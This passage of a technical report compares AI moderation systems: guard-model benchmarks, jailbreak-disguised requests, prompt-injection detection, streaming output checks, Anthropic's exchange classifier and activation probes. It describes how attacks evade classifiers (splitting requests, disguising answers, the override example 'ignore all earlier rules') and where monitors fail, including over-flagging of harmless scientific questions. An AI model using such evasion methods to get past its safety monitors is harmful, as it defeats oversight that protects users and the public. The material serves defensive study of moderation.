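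Hosted systems change without notice as well. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run from about six months earlier. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on requests had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%, probably because the vendor had updated it. GPT-5.2's detection rate had fallen by 4.3 points for no reason the team could identify, although they had requested the same dated version. A self-hoster who keeps the same weights and software avoids this problem.

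### Requests in disguise

People who expect a filter rarely ask plainly, so another test set uses disguised requests. It applies 13 known jailbreak techniques to 720 requests from the first set, 100 of them harmless. Some techniques change how the text is written, some put the request inside a story or a claim of authority, and some hide it among innocent questions. The set also includes 9,069 prompts from a tool that combines several techniques in one prompt, as well as prompts from two public collections. Of the set's 19,049 prompts, 1,945 are harmless.

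The harmless prompts matter most here. Each looks like an attack but asks for something innocent. The team labels these prompts harmless because it judges what the user wants, not how they ask. The specialised detectors had a median false-positive rate of 50.4% on these prompts, compared with 14.2% for the general models. The general models also had a higher median detection rate on three of the four collections.

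Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the disguised harmful requests, more than any other system, but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless look-alikes. On the stacked prompts it flagged 98.8% of the harmful ones and 95.9% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them. GPT-5.2 flagged 94.8% of the harmful stacked prompts and 7.5% of the harmless ones. Waibl and colleagues explain that specialised detectors react to the surface features of an attack, while general models can use their broad understanding of text to infer what the user wants.

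*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 open guards on 79,331 samples and treats recall (the detection rate) as the critical metric, on the ground that missing a harmful item is the greater risk. Lakera Guard's result shows the problem with relying on recall, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall.

The labels are open to objection because few people wrap an innocent question in a jailbreak, so on some services a detector that blocks every wrapper might annoy hardly anyone. A bank's customer assistant could block all role-play and odd formatting with little effect on its users, but a creative-writing app or a coding tool would lose many ordinary users. BELLS-O contains no real traffic, so it doesn't measure how often users send harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

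The ranking also changed partly because different systems were tested. Each specialised system was run only on the task its developer built it for, so the specialised systems in this test were five dedicated attack detectors, some with fewer than 100 million parameters. Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and Llama Guard 4 were not included, so the result does not show how well they handle disguised requests.

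The size of the gap is also uncertain. General models do better than detectors on every set, but by very different margins. On the team's own disguised set, the median false-positive rate is 52.3% for detectors and 9.2% for general models. On WildJailbreak, one of the public collections, the medians are 31.0% and 15.7%, and GPT-5.2's rate of 32.4% is higher than that of most detectors. The 836 harmless prompts from the stacking tool all contain the same innocent sentence, yet they count for a third of the weight in each system's average false-positive rate.

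Newer and larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms but didn't catch more attacks. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the test, wrongly flagged 12.5% of the look-alikes and detected 86.4% of the attacks, while GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 15.9% and detected 90.5%. These results come from a single run, and later models may behave differently.

When an API customer uses a closed model as a judge, the provider's own filter may block the request before the model answers. The team counted each such block as a "harmful" verdict, and on that basis Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the look-alikes. Without the blocks by Anthropic's classifiers, the figure is 3.5%, so most of its false alarms came from a filter that the customer did not choose and cannot adjust.

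One technique changes only the appearance of the text. Seventeen of the 19 systems caught less than half of the harmful requests disguised this way, and the two that did better flagged at least 88% of the harmless ones. These misses may matter less than they seem to, because BELLS-O tests moderators without the model they would protect. If that model cannot read the disguised request either, it cannot help with it.

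### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that tries to make a model drop its operator's instructions and follow someone else's. It often sits in a web page or email that the model reads for a user. On two public collections of injections, the order reversed again. PIGuard, an open-weight injection detector, caught 92.1% of them and flagged 0.3% of harmless items. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% but flagged 14.4% of harmless items. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2%.

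The general models were prompted to judge whether the text was harmful, but many injections ask for nothing harmful. For example, an instruction to ignore all earlier rules and write a poem attacks the operator's control, but the poem would hurt no one. A model prompted to look for harm lets it through, while a detector that reacts to the form of an attack catches it. Reacting to form is an advantage here, although it produced many false alarms on disguised requests.

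Results on the two collections support this. In the company deepset's collection, many injections carry low-harm instructions, and GPT-5.2 caught 36.5% while PIGuard caught 85.2%. In the other, GPT-5.2 caught 96.0% and PIGuard 99.0%. Waibl and colleagues say that a prompt written for injections might narrow the gap, but they did not test one. An operator whose model reads outside documents could use a dedicated detector to check the documents and a guard model or a general judge to check the user's requests.

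### Test items written by a language model

In the team's first run, Ministral-3b, a general model with only 3 billion parameters, scored about 97%, far ahead of the others. This looked suspicious because a modified Mistral model had written the synthetic requests. Language models leave statistical patterns in their text, and a judge from the same family may respond to those patterns instead of the content.

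To remove them, the team trained a rewriting model from outside the group under test:

1. They collected about 7,000 prompts written by people.
2. They had the Mistral model paraphrase each one in three styles.
3. They trained the rewriting model to turn each paraphrase back into something close to the original human wording.
4. They passed the 380 synthetic harmful requests through it.

Ministral-3b's detection rate fell from about 97% to about 94%, and no other system's score changed much. Only the 380 synthetic requests, out of 1,100 harmful ones, had changed, so the three-point drop corresponds to about 33 requests, or roughly 9% of the synthetic ones. Without this step, the benchmark would have ranked Ministral-3b partly on its relation to the model that wrote those requests.

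The team also compared each system's detection rate on synthetic requests with its rate on the rest. The Mistral-based systems showed no special advantage on the synthetic requests, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 19.6 percentage points higher on them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 12.2 points higher. Claude Haiku 4.5 had also selected the best synthetic requests from a larger pool, and the team cannot rule out that it favoured requests that Claude models detect more easily.

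The answers are harder to check because a Mistral-based model wrote all of them, leaving no human-written ones for comparison. The team had a different model rewrite them and assumes that this worked. Ministral-3b's 96.1% on answers, the highest score in that part of the test, is therefore one of the less reliable figures. Mistral's test of Shieldstral carries a similar risk because Mistral generated the test items itself.

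The same breakdown shows a larger gap, unrelated to synthetic text, between requests from public datasets and those the team wrote by hand. All 24 systems in this part of the test detected more of the public requests, often by a wide margin. PolyGuard-Qwen caught 98.6% of the public requests and 84.8% of the handwritten ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 97.9% and 91.0%. The public requests may be more blatant, and they include harm to minors, a category for which the team declined to write requests. Guard developers also train on public data, so some of these guards may have seen similar requests. Either way, a score on public data probably overstates how well a guard detects harmful requests.

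### Conditions that BELLS-O does not cover

BELLS-O tests moderators on one message at a time, so it does not cover attacks spread over several turns that each look harmless. It also does not cover agents that call tools, long documents, or attacks optimised automatically against a particular model. Nearly all the items are short and in English, and the earlier figures for Indonesian requests show how much language can matter.

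The latency figures favour guards that run locally, because they include only computation time for those guards. For API systems, they cover the full round trip from one server in the United States, including the network. Among API systems alone, the specialised ones were still about three times faster on clear requests and answers, compared with five times overall.

The team also left out the classifiers that providers run around their own models, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Customers cannot call these separately, so outsiders could not test them in the same way. The comparison therefore covers moderators that an API customer or self-hoster can deploy, which may not include the best text moderation in use.

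### The Artificial Analysis benchmark

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, worked with Nvidia on the other broad comparison, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Nvidia makes four of the 15 models in it, some of which appear in several modes. Artificial Analysis says that it conducted the analysis independently, and it publishes every prompt it used, so others can repeat the test. Neither this benchmark nor BELLS-O includes Shieldstral.

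Artificial Analysis used 7,232 requests from three public datasets and did not test answers. The headline score is the average of the three F1 scores:

- WildGuardTest supplies 1,699 requests, a mixture of synthetic and human-written ones.
- ToxicChat supplies 5,083 real requests to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic.
- XSTest supplies 450 handwritten requests, of which 250 are harmless but contain words that often appear in dangerous ones.

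XSTest contains the harmless but alarming requests that BELLS-O excludes, and ToxicChat has a more realistic share of harmful requests than BELLS-O. That share, 7%, is still far higher than the 100 in a million in the earlier example. A moderator with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 88% on ToxicChat and about 1% on the earlier example's traffic.

Some of Artificial Analysis's scores depend on text the firm wrote. Models such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Google's ShieldGemma need a policy from the operator, so the firm wrote one broad policy for each mechanism and used it on all three datasets. For ShieldGemma, this policy was broader than the four categories the model advertises. The firm also wrote a short prompt for the general gpt-oss models and describes their results as exploratory. BELLS-O reports a general model's detection rate under one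 prompt, while Artificial Analysis reports an F1 under another, and neither is the model's best possible result.

The latencies from the two benchmarks are not comparable either. Artificial Analysis ran the models on B200-class GPUs, a newer generation than the H100 in BELLS-O, and timed them on the machine that served them. It also used a different set of 450 requests and, in some cases, a different output format, which changes how many tokens a model generates.

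Latencies from BELLS-O and the Artificial Analysis test are not directly comparable. For gpt-oss-120b, the 0.72 seconds measured in BELLS-O includes a network trip to a hosting company and any delay caused by that company's other customers. The Artificial Analysis test ran the same model on a dedicated machine, with no network trip and one request at a time, so a faster result there would be due more to the hosting than to the model. Both benchmarks called OpenAI's moderation endpoint over the network, but from different places, so even those two timings would differ for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

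## Checking answers while they are being written

The latency figures for guard models cover one check on a finished text. Users also wait for the model to write that text, which usually takes much longer, so the point at which an operator runs the check usually matters more than the check's speed.

### Adding up the delay

As a formula, the delay that Khatri and colleagues give for one guard model on the request and another on the answer is

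L = T(input check) + T(model) + T(output check) + 2 × T(network).

Suppose each check takes 0.2 seconds, about what Qwen3Guard needed per request in BELLS-O, and each network trip takes 0.05 seconds. The protected model takes 10 seconds to write a 600-token answer at 60 tokens per second. With two checks and two network trips, the total is 0.2 + 10 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 10.5 seconds.

An operator can shorten the total time by sending the request to the guard and the protected model at the same time. The software holds back the model's first words until the request passes, so the input check adds no delay if it finishes before those words are ready. Running the output guard on the same machine as the model removes the remaining network trip. Together, the two changes reduce the total only from 10.5 to 10.2 seconds, because the model spends nearly all of that time writing.

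Running the input check in parallel with the model matters more if the user sees the answer as it arrives. If the model needs 0.3 seconds to produce its first token, running a 0.25-second check first delays that token to 0.55 seconds, while running it in parallel adds no delay. Khatri and colleagues cite guard latencies of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn, and a guard at the top of that range would still delay the first words by about a second, even in parallel. But if the model reasons for five seconds before it answers, even GuardReasoner, which takes over four seconds, could finish in time.

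Running the check in parallel wastes the model's work on any request that the guard blocks. If the model can call tools, the software must also hold back its tool calls until the request passes, because blocking the request can't undo an email that the model has already sent.

### Four ways to release an answer

The safest method is to hold back the whole answer until the guard has checked it. The user sees no harmful text that the guard can detect, but waits 10 seconds for the answer plus 0.2 seconds for the check.

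An operator can also release the answer in chunks, checking each one first. With 60-token chunks, the first text appears after 1.2 seconds, because the model takes one second to write it and the guard takes 0.2 seconds to check it. The guard checks each chunk while the model writes the next, so the user reads about a second behind the model and gets the last chunk after 10.2 seconds. Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock does this by default. Its guardrails hold one or more chunks and scan them before release, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

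Checking an answer while it is being written works only if the guard checks chunks at least as fast as the model writes them. A guard that took 4.4 seconds per chunk and checked one at a time would finish the tenth chunk after about 45 seconds.

The guard also needs the earlier text as context for each new chunk. If it reprocesses the whole answer so far each time, it processes 3,300 tokens for ten chunks of 60 tokens, instead of 600. In general, splitting an answer into n equal chunks multiplies the number of tokens processed by (n + 1)/2. Prompt caching avoids most of this repeated work by storing the guard's computations on text it has already processed.

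A third method is to show the text immediately and retract it if the guard flags it. If the guard checks only the complete answer, the user may already have read all of it, so some services check the text as it streams, slightly behind what the user sees. Microsoft offered such a mode to approved customers of its Azure OpenAI service in 2023 and warned that harmful passages might appear before the filter's signal arrived. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that the signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the violation. At roughly four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or about four seconds of text in this example. The app can delete the text from the screen, but the user may already have copied it.

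The fourth method is to score every token as it arrives. At 60 tokens per second, the guard has about 17 milliseconds per token. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for guards of this kind, so the check can finish before the next token is ready.

The table shows how the four methods handle the 600-token answer, assuming that everything from token 201 onward is harmful. It leaves out the time before the model's first token and any network delay. The token-level guard stops an answer after two flagged tokens in a row.

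| Method | First text appears | Last text appears if nothing is flagged | Harmful text already shown when the guard reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back the whole answer | 10.2 seconds | 10.2 seconds | None |
| Release checked chunks of 60 tokens | 1.2 seconds | 10.2 seconds | None if the guard flags the fourth chunk, 40 tokens if it flags only the fifth |
| Show at once, check the finished answer and retract | Almost at once | 10 seconds | All 400 harmful tokens, the earliest for about seven seconds |
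| Score every token | Almost at once | 10 seconds | One token if the guard reacts immediately, more if it reacts late |

An operator who controls the model's generation can also rewrite the flagged part. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports a test of this on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The system kept a 40-token buffer. When the guard model flagged something, the system deleted the recent text and steered the model towards a safer continuation, up to five times. A larger model judged 85.7% of the resulting answers safe, compared with 47.5% without the system, and rated their quality higher. The average added delay was 70 tokens, or about 1.2 seconds at 60 tokens per second.

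### Why unfinished text is hard to judge

Most safety datasets label whole answers, but a guard that scores unfinished text has to learn where the harm begins. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, used a language model to label each sentence in nearly 13,000 harmful answers. Only about 46% of the sentences were harmful. One answer first explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, and gives instructions only after the word "However".

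If developers give every token the label of the whole answer, the guard learns to treat a warning in a harmful answer as harmful. Kavumba and colleagues point out that it also learns to associate words such as "I" and "The" with harm, though many harmless answers begin with them too.

A guard trained on whole answers also works badly on unfinished ones. A 7-billion-parameter classifier that Li and colleagues trained this way flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it judged them whole and 36.8% when it judged them token by token. Its detection rate rose from 92.3% to 98.4%, but an operator could hardly accept losing more than a third of harmless answers.

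One reason for the false alarms is that the guard makes a separate judgment on every token. If it wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, with independent errors, it would stop 45% of harmless 600-token answers. Requiring two flagged tokens in a row would cut this to about 0.06%. Errors on neighbouring tokens usually occur together, so the real improvement is smaller.

### How streaming guards learn where harm begins

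Qwen3Guard's streaming and full-text versions both come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The streaming version has two small classifiers on its last layer, one that checks the request and one that checks each token of the answer. Both read the guard's hidden states, not the protected model's.

Its developers had to find the first harmful token in each answer that carried an "unsafe" or "controversial" label:

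1. They cut the answer off after each token and had several language models write continuations.
2. The full-text Qwen3Guard judged the completed answers. A token passed this test if at least 85% of its continuations were unsafe or controversial.
3. A much larger Qwen model then judged the cut-off text alone, without guessing what came next. This step was necessary because models sometimes write harmful continuations even after a harmless opening.
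4. The first token that both tests marked as harmful became the boundary. It and all later tokens received the answer's label, and all earlier tokens counted as safe.

The guard flags an answer only after flagging two tokens in a row, a rule the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls debouncing.

The developers report that the streaming version scores about two F1 points lower on average than the full-text version. For the 8-billion-parameter model in strict mode, average F1 over seven sets of English answers falls from 83.6% to 80.9%. On English requests, which both versions read in full, the streaming version does slightly better, 86.7% against 86.2%, so the loss on answers probably comes mainly from judging unfinished text. The smallest model's strict-mode F1 on requests in 30 less common languages also falls, from 72.2% to 61.5%, so an operator with users in many languages should probably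 avoid it.

The developers also measured how quickly the guard reacts. Human annotators often disagreed about the exact token where harm began, so they marked the first harmful sentence in each of 813 answers. In about 86% of the answers, the guard's first flag fell inside the marked sentence. On 569 samples that included the model's reasoning, the guard detected the harm within the first 128 tokens (about two seconds of writing at 60 tokens per second) in only 66.8% of cases. Reasoning text is long and loosely organised, so it is harder to judge.

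Kavumba and colleagues reran the test on the 813 answers with a slightly different measure. The 8-billion-parameter guard in strict mode flagged 89.9% by the end of the marked sentence and 2.2% later, and missed 7.9%. These figures are weak evidence about false alarms because all 813 answers are harmful, and the marked sentence comes first in 91% of them. A guard that flagged every answer at its second token would score almost perfectly. The guard wrongly flagged 4.6% of the harmless answers in XSTest.

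### Predicting harm before it appears

Kavumba and colleagues at SB Intuitions trained a guard, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. For each cut-off text, they sampled 16 continuations from four models, scored each finished answer with Qwen3Guard, and used the average as the training target. If 12 continuations scored 1 and the other four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. An opening that leads into instructions for a weapon can therefore score high before any instruction appears, while a common word such as "The" scores low.

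The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the 813 harmful answers on time and missed 4.9%. Its false-positive rate on XSTest was 4.5%, about the same as that of Qwen3Guard's streaming version. Its average F1 on six sets of answers was 81.9%, compared with 80.4% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version. The gain is modest and comes from the developers' own tests, but StreamGuard did not need a marked boundary in each training answer.

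Training on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average made the guard more cautious. On-time detection rose to 95.1%, but the false-positive rate on XSTest rose to 6.8% and the average F1 on answers fell to 79.0%.

StreamGuard also depends on assumptions about what a model would write next. It flagged 93.8% of the harmful answers on time when all the continuations came from a Llama model, and 85.9% when they all came from a Qwen model of similar size. The protected model may behave differently from both, and might be about to refuse when the guard predicts harm.

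### Stopping too early

Li and colleagues built a different streaming guard, the Streaming Content Monitor. They labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful, and trained the guard on both these labels and whole-answer labels. An extra training term penalises the guard for flagging an answer as harmful without flagging any of its tokens.

The operator sets a number k, and the system stops the answer after k flagged tokens, which need not be consecutive. When Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, but the detection rate fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low k for a children's service and a higher one for customer support, where false alarms annoy users more.

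The largest version averaged an F1 of 97.5% over harmful and harmless answers, and the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. For a 600-token answer, that is 108 tokens, or 1.8 seconds. But the test answers came from the same collection as the training answers. In *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the 7-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 74.5% on three other test sets.

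Fang and colleagues also doubt that reacting so early is a good sign. They had annotators mark the first harmful token in 300 answers and compared its position with where the guards intervened. Both Qwen3Guard's streaming version and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop answers before harmful text appeared, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the guards reacting to single keywords. Stopping a harmful answer early does no harm, but a guard that reacts to keywords will also stop harmless answers that contain them.

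NExT-Guard, the alternative from Fang and colleagues, skips token-level training. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states of a guard trained on whole texts into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Fang and colleagues picked the features, typically 32, that best separated harmful from harmless examples. Each token's score is a weighted sum of those features.

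NExT-Guard's average F1 on answers was 84.3%, compared with 75.7% for the 8-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard. The gap comes from one set, SafeRLHF, where the scores were 88.8% and 61.7%. On the other two sets, NExT-Guard averaged 82.1% and Qwen3Guard 82.7%. Fang and colleagues chose the features using examples from public benchmarks, so NExT-Guard may fit SafeRLHF's labelling rules better than a guard with a fixed policy could. Its higher F1 is therefore a weaker result than its better timing.

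### One classifier for the request and the answer

A streaming guard can judge the answer alone or together with the request. In 2025, Anthropic protected a model with two separate classifiers, one for the request and one that read only the answer as it streamed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past them. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces inside a longer text, so the input classifier misses it. In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer so that only someone who has seen the request can understand it.

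Disguise makes the model less useful to the attacker, though how much less varies. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions without disguise, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that used it.

Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then reads the answer together with the request, in batches of tokens, as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues used their existing input classifier for this without special training, and it needed about 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

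Paid testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | One exchange classifier |
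|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4, after 27 hours on average | 1, after 100 hours |

The exchange classifier's rate is about half as high, but two vulnerabilities are too few to establish a difference. If every query had the same chance of success against either system, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

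The two systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The difference in classifier size may matter more. The exchange classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, while the old output classifier was a smaller model, so some of the improvement may have come from using a more capable model. Still, a classifier that sees the request can catch disguises that a classifier of any size would miss if it saw only the answer. Anthropic later reduced compute use by sending only suspicious exchanges to its more compute-intensive classifier.

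### What a customer can build on a closed model

An API customer can use all four release methods because closed APIs commonly stream the answer's text as the model writes it. The customer's server can hold the text back, release it in chunks, retract it or pass it to a streaming guard such as the streaming Qwen3Guard. Li and colleagues note that a separate monitor also lets a business update its rules without retraining the protected model, which usually isn't possible through an API.

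The customer can also moderate the exchange by sending the request and the answer so far to Qwen3Guard's full-text version after each new chunk. A faster streaming guard stops harmful text sooner but is less accurate, as described above. For short answers, it may be simplest to hold back the whole text until it has been checked, because a 60-token reply takes only a second to write.

A customer has less control over generation than the provider or a self-hoster. It can close the connection when its guard flags something, but it usually can't go back 40 tokens and have the model continue from there. It would have to send a new request and wait for another answer.

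## Reading hidden states with probes

Most of a guard model's computation goes into turning text into hidden states, layer by layer. The last of these determines whether it answers "safe" or "unsafe". The protected model already computes hidden states for the same text to produce its answer. A probe scores those states, so the operator needs only a little extra arithmetic instead of a second model.

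Researchers have trained probes since 2016, at first to find out what information each layer of a network carries. Legilimens (2024), an early use of probes for moderation, ran a small classifier on features from the protected model's hidden states to score both requests and answers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google now uses probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini.

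### From a hidden state to a probability

The simplest probe is a weighted sum. It has one weight for each number in the hidden state x, so 4,096 weights for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, plus a constant b. Its score is

f = w·x + b,

where w·x means multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding up the products. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), turns the score into a probability of harm.

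Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, with x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1. Then w·x = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, the score is 1, and the probability is 0.73. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88.

Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect conversations and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Run them through the protected model and record the hidden states at one or more layers.
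3. Fit w and b. The loss for a conversation is −log(p) if it is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless, where p is the probe's probability. At p = 0.73, the loss is 0.31 for a harmful conversation and 1.31 for a harmless one. Training software adjusts w and b in small steps to lower the average loss, and the protected model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Choose a threshold on conversations that played no part in the fitting.

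A few thousand examples can be enough to train a probe. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175, of which 1,928 were short requests for help with cyberattacks and nearly all the rest were harmless.

Recording the hidden states can take more effort than fitting the probe. For a 200-token request, Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states contain about 26 million numbers, which take up about 52 MB at two bytes each. Saving them for 100,000 requests would take about 5 TB, or about 160 GB for a single layer. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, saved a small model's hidden states once and reused them to try about 100 settings per dataset. Cunningham and colleagues recomputed them during training instead, because moving the data in and out of the graphics card's memory took longer than running the model again.

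A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested the layers of Llama-3.3-70B separately and found that accuracy rose up to about layer 30 of 80, then slowly fell. Kramár and colleagues used a layer halfway through the model. Cunningham and colleagues joined the hidden states of every layer into one long vector and got worse results whenever they used fewer layers. A middle layer is therefore a sensible place to start, but an operator who can collect hidden states from all the layers will probably do better.

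### Combining the token scores

A probe gives each token its own score, f_1 to f_n for a text of n tokens, but the operator needs one score for the text. The simplest rule is the mean:

(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n) / n.

The mean uses every token, but a short harmful passage in a long text barely changes it. With the maximum, a single odd token can cause the whole text to be flagged.

An exponential moving average is a compromise. It starts at EMA_0 = 0 and updates at every token:

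EMA_j = αf_j + (1 − α)EMA_(j−1).

The text's score is the highest value the average reaches. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older tokens lose weight in the average. At α = 0.5, the newest token gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth.

Suppose α = 0.5, the threshold is 2, and a four-token text has the scores −2, 4, −2 and −2. Its moving averages are −1, 1.5, −0.25 and −1.125. The highest is 1.5, so the text passes. A text with the scores −2, 3, 3 and 3 has the moving averages −1, 1, 2 and 2.5. The average reaches the threshold at the third token, so the system flags the text.

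| Rule | Scores −2, 4, −2, −2 | Scores −2, 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.5 (passes) | 1.75 (passes) |
| Maximum | 4 (flagged) | 3 (flagged) |
| Highest moving average, α = 0.5 | 1.5 (passes) | 2.5 (flagged) |

At this threshold, only the moving average separates the isolated spike from the sustained run. It dampens spikes but doesn't remove them, so a score of 5 on the second token of the first text would have triggered a flag. A smaller α would dampen spikes more but react more slowly.

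In attention pooling, the probe learns which tokens to count. It has two lists of weights, q and v. The product v·x_j is the token's score, as before, and q·x_j sets how much that score counts:

Σ_j exp(q·x_j)(v·x_j) / Σ_j exp(q·x_j).

If q·x_j is the same for every token, the result is the plain mean. Suppose it is 2 for the second token of the first text and 0 for the others. That token gets about 71% of the weight, and the score is about 2.3, so the system flags the text. The software can update the score at each new token by keeping only running totals of the fraction's numerator and denominator.

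The learned weights can also emphasize the wrong words. In one request shown by McKenzie and colleagues, "jammer" scored high, but the probe put most of the weight on the harmless-sounding words "research" and "purposes", so the request as a whole scored low.

Kramár and colleagues compared these rules on short requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their test had 918 requests for help with cyberattacks, 33,132 ordinary requests, and a set of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a well-known breach happened. The table also includes results for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a judge.

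| Method | Attacks missed | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 1.05% | 11.4% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.0% | 16.8% |
| Attention pooling | 10.0% | 0.3% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 0.3% | 14.1% |

The attention probe missed about 13 more of the 918 attacks than the full language model and flagged fewer of the harmless security questions. Some of its advantage over the other probes may come from the small neural network it applies to each hidden state before pooling, rather than from the pooling itself. The ranking changes on very long prompts, where attention pooling does much worse.

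### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

To stop an answer partway through, an operator needs a reliable score at every token. Training labels usually cover whole conversations, so developers of streaming guards searched for the point where harm begins or sampled possible continuations. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic kept the whole-conversation labels and changed how the probe learns from them.

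Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to harmful instructions. If every token counts equally in the loss, training pushes the probe's predictions for that paragraph towards "harmful" in one conversation and "harmless" in the other. The loss is lowest when the probe gives every token in the paragraph a 0.5 probability of "harmful", although nothing in it is harmful.

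Their first change is to smooth the scores. During training, each position's score is the average over the last 16 tokens, so one token with a freak score cannot make a whole conversation look harmful. The second change is to weight the loss towards the positions that look most harmful. If z_t is the smoothed score at position t, the weight of that position is

exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ),

where the sum runs over all positions. The constant τ sets how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

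Suppose a conversation has three positions with smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 3. The last position gets 99.5% of the weight. The effect on the loss depends on the label:

| Label of the conversation | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

Training barely penalizes the probe for scoring the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless. The probe can therefore learn to keep scores low until harmful content appears, as a system must do to judge an unfinished answer. In a harmless conversation, training heavily penalizes a false alarm at even one position. This suits live moderation, where one false alarm is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

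The weights have to increase with the score itself, not with its distance from zero. Otherwise, a confident "harmless" score on the opening of a harmful conversation would get a large weight, and the original problem would return.

When the probe runs on live text, the software replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. A common rule of thumb for matching a window of M tokens is α = 2/(M + 1). For 16 tokens this gives an α of about 0.12, so the average reacts much more slowly than it does with the α of 0.5 in the example above.

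Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together. Probes with neither change missed the most attacks, either change alone helped, and both together worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. Training on the highest score so far also did worse, likely in part because only the highest-scoring token then influences each update.

### A probe against a fine-tuned classifier

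Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe, which ran on the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4, with two separate classifiers that read the text: a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and an internal model about a third of its size. All three judged the answer together with the request, and the team set each threshold to flag 0.1% of the ordinary conversations in WildChat.

The test set held about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training data included no exchanges from these testers. The probe's attack success rate was about 1.4%, lower than the smaller classifier's and slightly higher than that of the classifier built on Haiku 4.5.

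The comparison probably overstates how well all three systems stop attacks. The team counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared. The exchanges were also a fixed collection, so the attackers could not study the probe's mistakes and adjust.

The probe also flagged more harmless science requests than the text classifiers did. A threshold that flags 0.1% of general conversation may flag a larger share of questions from chemists and biologists, who would then get the extra refusals. This suggests that the probe responds partly to a conversation's subject, not only its purpose. An operator with many scientific users should probably measure false positives on their questions separately before letting a probe block anything.

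The probe's training labels were probabilities from a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4 fine-tuned as a classifier, although labels from the team's ordinary pipeline worked about as well. About a quarter of the training data was enough, and more examples did not improve the probe.

### What a probe costs to run

Each weight in a linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition, so a probe that covers L layers of width d takes about 2 × L × d operations per token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues assume 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives about 377,000 operations. A guard model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a guard with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

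The assumed dimensions are wrong. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, the figures McKenzie and colleagues also use. The probe therefore needs 2 × 62 × 5,376, or about 667,000, operations per token, and the guard needs about 12,000 times as many, not about 21,000. This hardly changes the conclusion, because the protected model needs about 54 billion operations per token and the probe adds about a thousandth of a percent.

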